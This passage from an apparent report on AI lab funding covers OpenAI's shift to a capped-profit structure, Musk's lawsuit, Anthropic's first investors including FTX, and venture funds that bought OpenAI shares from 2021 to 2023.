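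Karnofsky's possible gift is the only option in the table that a safety-motivated funder made conditional on OpenAI's legal form. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others, reported that the plan to create a for-profit had annoyed Karnofsky. Altman told her that Karnofsky might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, and suggested $100 million. That would have covered less than five months of DeepMind's 2016 expenses, so it would only have delayed OpenAI's need for more capital. OpenAI passed up a chance to let a safety-motivated donor hold it to its nonprofit structure, but the donor could not have paid for what the founders wanted to build.

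Brockman was still reluctant to give up the nonprofit in January 2018. He emailed Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that keeping it meant trying their best to remain a nonprofit. But in the same email he reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

Musk preferred to fund OpenAI through Tesla. He forwarded an email in which Karpathy proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", and called this the only path that could even hope to compete with Google. In September, when the founders were discussing a chip company that Tesla might buy, Sutskever had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximize its shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission.

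Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he told Brockman and Sutskever that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. He put its chance of staying relevant against Google at zero. He was wrong about that, but the founders largely agreed with him about how much money OpenAI needed.

### How capped-profit shares worked

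In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which took over most of its staff. It was a limited partnership in which the nonprofit was in charge as the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, who contributed money or work without running the company.

Investors in OpenAI LP could receive a share of the profits up to a fixed multiple of their investment. Anything above that went to the nonprofit. Each investor negotiated the multiple separately, and in the first round it was 100, according to OpenAI's announcement (2019).

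A $10 million investment in the first round could return at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion.

| What the stake would pay without a cap | What the investor keeps | What the nonprofit gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

If the $10 million had bought 1% of the company, OpenAI would have had to pay out $100 billion in total before the cap took effect. If later rounds had diluted the stake to 0.5%, the figure would have been $200 billion.

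Very few investments return 100 times the original amount. When Google bought DeepMind, Founders Fund's stake was worth at most about 77 times its original investment, so a 100-fold cap would not have reduced the fund's return.

OpenAI's founders expected that a lab that succeeded in building AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors and staff, and they wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. A cap on returns that applies only in that case makes sense to someone who believes AGI could transform the economy.

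The cap did much less to change investors' incentives before then. An investor whose stake was worth 20 times the original investment still gained from every extra dollar of profit, just like a shareholder in any other company. A lower cap would have weakened this incentive sooner. In March 2018, Altman was considering a limit of 50 times the original investment for the large companies interested in investing. A year later, the first-round investors got a limit of 100 times, which OpenAI described as matching the risks they were taking.

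Later investors had a lower cap on their returns. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman described the cap as "single digits now" in 2021, apparently meaning the limit for new investors. The press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI never confirmed this and later dropped the cap.

The nonprofit also had legal control of the company, OpenAI LP, through its board. The company's main duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the lab had adopted in 2018. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could own a stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including over payouts.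 Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

These unusually strong powers left investors with very little say on paper. But a funder without a vote can still refuse to pay for the next round. After Musk stopped his donations in 2017, the lab needed Hoffman's help to cover salaries. An investor that supplied both billions of dollars and computers would have much more influence through its ability to withhold them.

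### The first investors and Microsoft

Altman told Musk on March 6, 2019 that Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, had led the first round. He wrote that all the investors understood that "they should never expect a profit". According to the public announcement, Hoffman's money came from his charitable foundation.

It is hard to know how seriously Khosla Ventures took the warning. A charitable foundation can reasonably treat an investment almost as a gift, but a venture firm is supposed to earn a return for its clients. Start-up investors also know that most of their bets may fail, so being told to expect nothing does little to deter them when the contract allows them to make 100 times their money. Under this report's definitions, Khosla Ventures was a conventional investor.

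In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, the founders wrote that they had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit. They left this out of the published version and wrote instead that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than seven times what all of OpenAI's donors had given. Microsoft also rented out the computing power OpenAI needed.

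OpenAI had been much warier of Microsoft three years earlier. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI evaluate Microsoft's software and help promote its cloud service. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous". Altman said he had reacted the same way, and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. Musk objected that OpenAI would look like part of Microsoft's marketing, but did not mention Microsoft's attitude to AI risk.

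In March 2018 Zilis reported that the four or five large companies interested in capped shares seemed willing to buy them just to get access to OpenAI. By late 2018 Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

The investment terms are better evidence of how OpenAI's founders chose their first investors than the company's description of them as "mission-aligned", since companies usually say something of the kind. Investors had to accept the cap, the nonprofit's control and the possibility of losing their whole investment for the sake of the Charter. These terms probably deterred some people who cared only about money, but they did not require anyone to be worried about AI, and a company that wanted early access to the technology could accept them as easily as a philanthropist could.

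The founders cared more consistently about control than about their backers' beliefs. They rejected Musk's majority stake and the move to Tesla because either would have put someone else in charge. They accepted a board member from Open Philanthropy, whose single vote could not overrule the rest, and sold shares to Hoffman, Khosla Ventures and Microsoft while keeping the nonprofit in control. Hoffman had also earned their trust by paying the bills in 2017, so his views on AI risk may not have mattered.

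### What the donors were left with

A gift to a charity does not give the donor a share in what the charity later creates, so the donors who had funded OpenAI's first years owned none of it when it began to sell shares in 2019. Musk's $38 million would have entitled him to as much as $3.8 billion if he had invested it on the first round's terms. Open Philanthropy received a board seat but no financial stake in return for its $30 million.

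In OpenAI's defense, the charity that the donors had supported still controlled the company and would receive everything above the cap. The donors had given their money to benefit humanity, so they had little reason to object to making no profit themselves. But the charity was now last in line for the profits, and first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money before it received anything from their stakes.

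According to Altman, OpenAI offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company, and he declined. When Altman sent him the draft announcement in 2019, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

Musk felt differently in October 2022, when he learned that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion. He texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch" and that he had provided almost all of the early funding. According to OpenAI's figures, he gave at most a third of the nonprofit's donations, although his share may well have been higher in the first two years.

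Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026 on two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves with money given for a public purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had attached no conditions to his donations, as The Decoder (2026) reported.

The emails partly support both sides. OpenAI has pointed out that Musk agreed in 2017 that it should become a for-profit, and the messages from that summer confirm this. But after the talks collapsed, Musk told the others they could continue as a nonprofit if they committed to stay. Within two days, Brockman and Sutskever said they wanted to do so, and Altman told Musk he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Eighteen months later, they announced OpenAI LP.

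On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026).

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time, and said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. By May 26, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026).

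## Anthropic's first two rounds, 2021 to 2022

When Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, he knew roughly what a large model cost. He had led the work on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), OpenAI gave him 50% to 60% of its computing power for the project, which cost tens of millions of dollars. Amodei and his colleagues had also found scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more computing power, more data and larger models. These laws implied that each new generation of models would cost far more than the last, so anyone who wanted to compete had to raise money soon. One of the people who left with Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that they were "on a clock".

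Anthropic began with 15 to 20 employees. It announced a Series A of $124 million on May 28, 2021, and a Series B of $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 employees. The second round, about $14.5 million per employee, was to build what Anthropic called "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for safety research. Most of the money was presumably for computers.

### The investors Anthropic named

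Anthropic named eight investors in its two announcements and mentioned unnamed "others" in the first.

| Investor | Round | Position at the time | Ties to effective altruism or work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | A (lead) and B | Co-founder of Skype | Had funded work on AI risk for years |
| Dustin Moskovitz | A | Co-founder of Facebook | Main funder of Open Philanthropy, with his wife |
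| Center for Emerging Risk Research | A and B | Nonprofit funder, later renamed Polaris Ventures | Close to effective altruism |
| Eric Schmidt | A | Former head of Google | Not an effective altruist |
| James McClave | A and B | Private investor | None stated |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | B (lead) | Head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | Effective altruist who funded work on AI risk |
| Caroline Ellison | B | Co-head of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm | Effective altruist |
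| Nishad Singh | B | Head of engineering at FTX | Effective altruist |

Six of the eight therefore had ties to effective altruism or had spent money on AI risk, and the best known had stated their views publicly. Six months before the Series A, Kahn wrote that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor about the danger that AI might destroy humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that Bankman-Fried backed several efforts to reduce the same danger. Anthropic's founders were also close to effective altruism. Semafor described Dario Amodei as a believer in 2023, although his sister Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

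Schmidt invested for more ordinary reasons. He knew Amodei's then-girlfriend (now wife) socially, and the two men had talked about technology while Amodei was still at OpenAI. Schmidt told Kantrowitz that such an early investor has "essentially no data" about the product, the market or the revenue and has to judge the people. He thought Amodei was a brilliant scientist and expected Anthropic to be an interesting research lab. Schmidt had also just finished chairing a US government commission on AI and national security that urged the country to stay ahead of China, which suggests he did not want AI to slow down.

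Demis Hassabis may have been one of the unnamed investors. In May 2026 the Financial Times, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that he had put his own money into Anthropic as an angel investor. It gave neither the amount nor the round.

Hassabis had long taken the dangers of AI seriously, so he may have wanted another careful lab to exist. But he also invested in a London start-up incubator and in companies founded by former colleagues, including Mustafa Suleyman's Inflection AI, so backing a talented scientist was normal for him, whatever he thought about safety. His stake in Anthropic was more unusual because he ran Google's AI lab and Anthropic became one of its main rivals.

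### How Amodei found his backers

Tallinn met Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to study the dangers of advanced AI. Accounts differ on who approached whom about Anthropic. According to Semafor, Tallinn approached Amodei. But according to Forbes.kz, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others (*Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* [How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire], 2026, in Russian).

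Both accounts could be true if Tallinn called first and Amodei asked for money later. Who approached whom still matters, because only an approach by Amodei would suggest that Anthropic chose its investor.

Anthropic reached Moskovitz through a family connection. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was married to Daniela Amodei and had once been Dario's roommate. He advised Moskovitz to invest, according to Remmelt Ellen, an organizer in the AI safety field who published a long criticism of Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz and Karnofsky had been funding work on AI risk for years, so they might well have supported a safety-focused lab run by strangers.

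Wei Dai's experience is better evidence that Anthropic sought out people who feared AI. Dai is a computer scientist known for early work on digital money and for writing about AI risk. Anthropic invited him to invest in its first round, and he declined. He recalls that the company also invited a number of effective altruists and rationalists, members of an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. It seemed to him that Anthropic wanted their implicit endorsement.

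Dai wondered whether Anthropic might instead have wanted safety-minded people to monitor it, but the terms made him doubt this. As he remembers them, small investors like him would have bought their shares through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools money for a single investment. The vehicle's manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have held all the votes. Anthropic told him that this was common for start-ups. Dai believes that, but points out that such a vehicle can also pass the votes on to its investors.

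An endorsement from these investors could have helped Anthropic hire. Many of the researchers it wanted cared about AI safety, and Anthropic ended its Series A announcement by advertising for staff. Tallinn has said it is plausible that "aligned" investors helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure. If they did, Anthropic had a business reason to prefer them, just as the founders in Hsu's study had a business reason to accept lower bids from well-known venture capitalists.

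### Whether venture firms would have paid

People involved disagree about whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. According to Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), venture capitalists were unconvinced by the company in 2021, when it had no revenue or public product. Daniela Amodei told Forbes that investors did not yet see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing".

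Tallinn remembers the market differently. In a 2025 exchange with Ellen, he wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. Without him, he wrote, Anthropic would probably have taken venture money from the start, as several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. He thought it could have raised as much that way, perhaps at a better valuation. He had the impression that the founders "did not want the VC profit-motive to play a big part" in their early strategy.

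If Tallinn is right, Anthropic passed up money that was easier to raise, and possibly a higher valuation, to get the investors it preferred. But he was guessing at what the founders wanted, and he had a motive to believe other investors were available, because his decision to fund a lab he considered dangerous is much easier to defend if somebody else would have funded it anyway. Daniela Amodei knew more about the fundraising, although founders of successful companies also tend to emphasize how many people doubted them.

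The next round partly supports her account. Even after ChatGPT had made AI fashionable, most traditional venture firms stayed away from Anthropic, according to Forbes. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who led the $450 million Series C in May 2023, wrote two long memos to persuade her partners. But that round valued Anthropic at $5 billion, and the company was well behind OpenAI. In 2021 Anthropic needed little more than a quarter as much money, at a much lower valuation, during a boom in start-up investment, so a venture firm might well have backed the team that built GPT-3.

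None of these accounts names a venture firm that made an offer and was refused. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he promised investors a team with the talent to build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the cost. That pitch could have appealed to venture firms with no opinion about human extinction.

According to Forbes, Amodei raised $1.1 billion from billionaires before Spark invested. The two announced rounds total only $704 million, and a $300 million investment from Google in early 2023 would account for most of the difference.

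### FTX's $500 million and its missing votes

Most of the Series B came from FTX, which reportedly paid $500 million, or 86% of the round. The other investors contributed about $80 million, less than Anthropic had raised in the Series A. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but the safety-motivated investors outside FTX provided far less than Anthropic now wanted to spend. Without Bankman-Fried's money, Anthropic would have had to find a large conventional investor a year earlier or build less.

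Kantrowitz reports that FTX got 13.56% of Anthropic. If that was its stake right after the Series B, the post-money valuation was about $3.7 billion. Dai recalls a valuation of $1 billion for the Series A, which would have given its investors a combined 12.4%. On these rough figures, the Series B would then have diluted their combined stake to about 10.5%, less than FTX held alone.

But its shares carried no votes, and Bankman-Fried did not get a seat on the board. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, but that there were enough "red flags" to justify these restrictions. Amodei said Bankman-Fried went on to behave far worse than he had expected.

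Amodei gave this explanation in 2025, after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and people who had done business with him had reason to remember being suspicious. Amodei may also have wanted to keep control of the company, as founders usually do, and found an investor who didn't insist on votes. Still, Tallinn also says that FTX bought non-voting shares, so Anthropic was cautious about Bankman-Fried at the time, whatever the reason.

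The founders thus withheld votes from the man who supplied most of their money, even though he belonged to the same movement as many of their supporters and said he shared their concern about AI. Similarly, in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever did not want Musk to have power over OpenAI, though they agreed with him about the danger of AI.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and people on an effective altruism forum asked whether it held a majority of Anthropic's votes and who would control the company if it did. FTX's shares were non-voting, so its bankruptcy managers could only sell them, which they did in 2024.

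Investors in the first round got somewhat more influence. Moskovitz had his observer seat. Tallinn did not want to be a director, but he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries, and he argued for Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and by then worked at Open Philanthropy, so he was a natural representative for both main Series A investors. He served on the board until 2024. Nothing suggests that Tallinn or Moskovitz got the right to stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

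### What early backers heard about the frontier

Some early backers thought they had been promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, which would have mattered more than a board seat. Such a promise would have answered the main objection to starting the company, because a lab that advances the frontier puts pressure on its competitors to catch up.

Moskovitz reportedly said he had sincerely believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. His remark is no longer online, and the account comes from someone who says he read it before its removal. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, formed a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier to study their safety but release only its second-best ones, waiting for a competitor to release something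 better before catching up. A later critic of Anthropic reports that Nishad Singh of FTX got the same impression as Moskovitz.

Anthropic's behavior at first fit this description. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but had not released it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first, and had begun to offer it to the public once the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

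The argument began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' models. Some observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Others replied that Claude 3 was barely better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most tests and worse than a newer version of it on some, so the frontier had hardly moved. That defense soon stopped applying, as Anthropic released later models that clearly led the field.

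Anthropic employees have mostly answered that the company never promised to stay behind the frontier. When asked at a social event about Moskovitz's belief, some said this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been the company's practical priority a couple of years earlier. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he had understood the early strategy as a looser one, in which Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. In his view, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, replaced this with something more definite. The policy lets Anthropic build more capable models as long as its safety measures keep up, and doesn't require it to stay behind other developers.

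These replies came from individual employees. They are compatible with what Moskovitz and Gwern remember, because Amodei could have described an intention that his listeners took as a commitment. It is less likely that several experienced people misunderstood him in the same way if he had said nothing fairly reassuring.

It is also unclear whether the reassurance brought in any money. Gwern's conversation took place about six months after the Series B, the date of Moskovitz's is uncertain, and the report about Singh is second-hand. If Moskovitz or Bankman-Fried invested because of such a promise, they could have asked for it in the contract, but nobody has claimed that either of them asked.

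By April 2023 Anthropic was making a quite different pitch to possible Series C investors. In a presentation reported by TechCrunch, it proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available. Anthropic could have built such a model without releasing it, but conventional investors do not usually put a billion dollars into a product that the company doesn't plan to release.

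### Money that doesn't care

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He thought it was "great to have this safety-focused thing", but he also considered it "proliferation", since one more lab could make the others move faster. Around the time he invested, he discussed this on a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He went ahead because he expected the company to exist anyway and preferred that its shareholders care about safety.

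Tallinn's argument depends on whether Anthropic could have raised the $124 million elsewhere. If a venture firm would have supplied it, Tallinn and his fellow investors took that firm's place. They could support a director like Muehlhauser and would not press for quick sales, and any profit would go to people who planned to spend much of it on AI safety. If no firm would have supplied the money, they helped to start another frontier lab.

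Even in the first case, a venture firm that misses out on Anthropic still has $124 million and will look for another company to invest in, which may well be another AI developer. Tallinn's investment could therefore improve Anthropic while increasing the total amount of money going into AI. To reduce the total, he would have had to persuade investors to leave the industry, and buying shares in a promising lab is more likely to attract them.

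The early backers gave Anthropic some time without a venture capitalist on its board. This lasted two years, until Razavi joined after the Series C. During those years, Anthropic kept Claude from the public for months when it had a chance to release it before ChatGPT. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic had waited in order to deal with safety concerns. Investors who wanted revenue might have objected, so this is probably the best example of what displacing them achieved. But the founders may have had enough control to make the same decision with other shareholders.

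The early money made later investment possible by paying for the first version of Claude and keeping the team together until Spark, Google, Salesforce and other companies were ready to invest in 2023. By then, conventional investors who would not risk money on a lab with no model in 2021 could invest in one with a working model. Tallinn and Moskovitz had in effect taken the early risk for investors who didn't share their worries.

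FTX displaced other investors only temporarily. Sam Bankman-Fried's company had provided 71% of the money in Anthropic's first two rounds, but it went bankrupt, and the managers who sold its Anthropic shares had to get a good price for FTX's customers. They had no reason to look for buyers who cared about AI risk.

### The argument over Tallinn's investment

In 2025, Ellen criticized Anthropic's founders as well as its investors. He argued that Amodei and his colleagues had behaved as "moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI, where they made GPT-3 much larger than its predecessors and published research that showed other labs how to do the same. They then founded Anthropic, which became another competitor.

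He also saw a pattern in the three labs' histories. Founders who distrust the existing lab promise to be safer, and people worried about AI provide the first money and many of the first employees. The new lab then comes to depend on a large technology company for computing power, and the safety-minded supporters lose their influence. He thought those supporters should have agreed among themselves not to help start another company building AGI.

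The pattern fits DeepMind and OpenAI only loosely. Thiel, who was not a safety campaigner, provided DeepMind's first large investment, and OpenAI's founders were worried about Google from the start. Ellen also acknowledged that his case was one-sided. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong, and that he would have quit long ago if he had agreed with them. Still, Ellen's question about the investors does not depend on the rest of his history, because if Anthropic needed their support, they could have withheld it.

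Tallinn answered that Anthropic would not have had a harder time without him, but he accepted one form of the criticism as fair. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that people should choose as if they were setting a rule for everyone who reasons as they do, an idea associated with functional decision theory. Each safety-minded investor can truthfully say that one refusal would change nothing, but if they all reason this way, people who think the lab is dangerous end up funding it, and none of them feels responsible.

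Dai had followed the stricter rule, though he says he doesn't rely on that theory. He did not want to signal that starting another lab was a good idea or that he trusted its leaders to be careful. He had read "The Big Blob of Compute", a private document of Amodei's about scaling, which left him uneasy about Amodei's views on safety. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. The decision cost him a large gain, as by 2025 Anthropic was planning a round at a valuation of $170 billion, 170 times the figure he remembers from 2021.

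One critic told Dai that his money would have been too small to matter and that he could have invested and then criticized Anthropic in public. Another participant disagreed, arguing that early investors make much more difference than later ones and that many of Anthropic's first employees joined because people concerned with safety seemed to approve of it. An investor who criticizes the company may also be shut out of its next round and stands to lose money if regulators listen.

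The round went ahead without Dai, which supports Tallinn's view that a single refusal has little effect. But Dai would have been a minor investor in a pooled vehicle. Tallinn led the round, and a lead investor normally negotiates the terms and gives other investors the confidence to join. His refusal would have deprived Anthropic of more money and a stronger endorsement. After reading Tallinn's reply, Ellen himself accepted that the company could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture firms anyway.

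By then Tallinn had given up on part of his original plan. In 2023 he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not join Musk in signing the open letter calling for a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that people at the labs were concerned in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but wasn't sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be building such systems. He now wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use for training.

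When he defended his investment two years later, he put less weight on steering the company and more on his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The faster AI advanced, he reasoned, the more his shares would be worth and the more the world would need his donations. He said he could not clearly imagine a better world in which he had refused to invest, but admitted it was hard to know whether such investments did more good than harm.

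The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, by Ellen's count. Tallinn said about half of his philanthropy did not appear in those figures. But he could not easily sell shares in a private company, and he conceded that his policy would not work well if advanced AI arrived before he could sell them.

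## Accelerationist venture funds buy into OpenAI, 2021 to 2023

While Jaan Tallinn was buying Anthropic shares to keep out investors who didn't care about safety, OpenAI's employees were selling some of their holdings to venture funds. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, Peter Thiel of Founders Fund and Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures, who lead three of these funds, think slowing AI down would be a serious mistake.

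### The argument for speed

Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes. He therefore says any slowdown in AI will "cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

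His other main argument is that military, economic and cultural strength all come from technology, so democracies that fall behind will lose to autocracies. On this view, careful developers who slow down just let someone worse take the lead.

The manifesto also gives investors a flattering account of their work. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. At that rate, an AI product that earned its makers $1 billion would be worth about $49 billion to everyone else. But Nordhaus averaged over past technologies, so the figure is little help in judging one that might do enormous harm.

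The claim about lives is the strongest part of the case, and many people who fear AI accept that delay does harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. But about eight billion people are alive today, so a year spent on safety would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 5% could easily believe a year of work would reduce it that much, but someone who puts it at practically zero could not.

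Andreessen is in the second group, but he hardly argues for that position in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign that he says has demoralized society for sixty years. His argument about rivals is a better answer to a worried reader, because a delay saves nobody if a reckless competitor builds the same system anyway. Sam Altman reasoned similarly in 2015, when he proposed a lab that would get to AI before Google. Still, the argument only requires democracies to stay ahead, and a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

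Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reach a similar conclusion from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy. Life does this well and intelligent life does it better, so they think the universe favors larger and smarter civilizations. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to where they are useful. They argue that regulators cannot understand such a complicated system well enough to steer it, and that regulation slows its adaptation by suppressing variety. They base this last point on a theorem in biology that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members.

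Jezos and bayeslord say they want to follow the "will of the universe". A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish younger organisms. The doctor may understand the nitrogen cycle, but that gives him no reason to let her die. Similarly, a physical tendency toward greater energy use doesn't oblige anyone to promote it.

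### Where Andreessen, Khosla and Thiel differ

Andreessen named the pseudonymous authors Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", but he disagrees with them about the future of humanity. He calls the combination of markets and technology "pro-human" and expects machines to work for people. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to leave biology behind as it spreads to the stars.

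Khosla made a more practical case. In a November 2023 opinion article for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote of free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. The next month he dismissed the existential risk from AI, Fortune (2023) reported. Reid Hoffman, another early OpenAI backer, agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks but said so much less stridently.

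Khosla and Andreessen both want democracies to win, but they disagree about how. In March 2024 they argued on X about open-source models, which anyone can download. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project, and Andreessen defended open development. Khosla's firm owned part of OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, so his position also suited his investment.

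Thiel's view changed the most. He gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in the 2000s, when it hoped to build a safe superintelligence, and spoke in 2009 of saving the world. He was still willing to help fund OpenAI in 2015. In a 2019 New York Times article attacking Google's AI work in China, he treated AI mainly as a military technology.

In a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023, Thiel complained that Yudkowsky's circle had gone from wanting to build the future to wanting to stop it. He also criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom for considering worldwide surveillance and global government as protection against dangerous technology. Thiel had come to fear these measures more than the dangers they were meant to prevent.

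Thiel has always been less enthusiastic about AI than Andreessen. He has long argued that progress outside computing stalled decades ago, and he told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he wanted to try AI because the alternative was stagnation. He expected AI to be about as important as the internet. The term "accelerationist" therefore fits his opposition to a slowdown better than his hopes for the technology.

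### What the venture funds bought

Khosla Ventures first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the investment was so large that Khosla sent his investors an apology, according to Fortune (2026). The other funds mostly bought in through secondary sales, in which employees sold them "profit units", or rights to a share of OpenAI's future profits.

| Date | Buyer | Amount | Value put on OpenAI | Who received the money |
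|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Microsoft | Up to $2 billion | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| 2021 | Buyers in a secondary sale | Unclear | About $14 billion | Existing holders |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion | Unconfirmed | OpenAI |
| April 2023 | Venture funds | About $300 million | $27 billion to $29 billion | Employees |
| Planned for late 2023 | Group led by Thrive Capital | Unclear | $86 billion | Employees |

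The 2021 valuation comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Davit Kirakosyan of Investing.com. The buyers in the 2021 sale are less well documented than those in 2023. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, names Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz as backers and says most of them invested in the April 2023 sale.

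Thrive, Joshua Kushner's New York firm, invested nearly $130 million (Beltran, 2023, *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital*). If all of it went into the April sale, the other buyers invested about $170 million between them. Like Sequoia and Tiger Global, Thrive had no declared position on the pace of AI, so the largest known buyer was a conventional investor.

It is unclear whether Founders Fund bought a stake in OpenAI by 2023. It was in talks to buy shares alongside Thrive in January 2023, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI in Talks for $29 Billion Value, WSJ Says* (2023). Fortune (2025), reporting on a 2025 funding round, listed Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia separately from OpenAI's new investors. That suggests Founders Fund already owned a stake, but it may have bought it after 2023.

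The venture funds paid $300 million for about 1% of OpenAI, at a valuation of $29 billion. Their investment was only 3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft invested the same year. According to Quartz (2026), Musk testified that Microsoft's investment convinced him OpenAI was straying from its nonprofit mission. The sale to the venture funds does not seem to have alarmed anyone in the same way.

The venture money went to the staff, so it didn't pay for any computers either. It did help OpenAI keep them when other companies were competing for AI researchers, though any other buyer with the cash would have helped just as much. The Information, a technology news site, put the workforce at about 400, so the sale averaged $750,000 per employee, although only some of them sold. Staff sales since 2021 eventually came to nearly $3 billion, which Mascarenhas, in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion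 in Shares*, considered unusually large for such a young business.

Microsoft's money gave it far more influence over OpenAI than the venture funds had. In 2022, the goal OpenAI's staff heard about most was $100 million in revenue, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. Altman had told them that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that revenue before investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. No venture fund is known to have set OpenAI a comparable target.

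### Whether OpenAI wanted accelerationists

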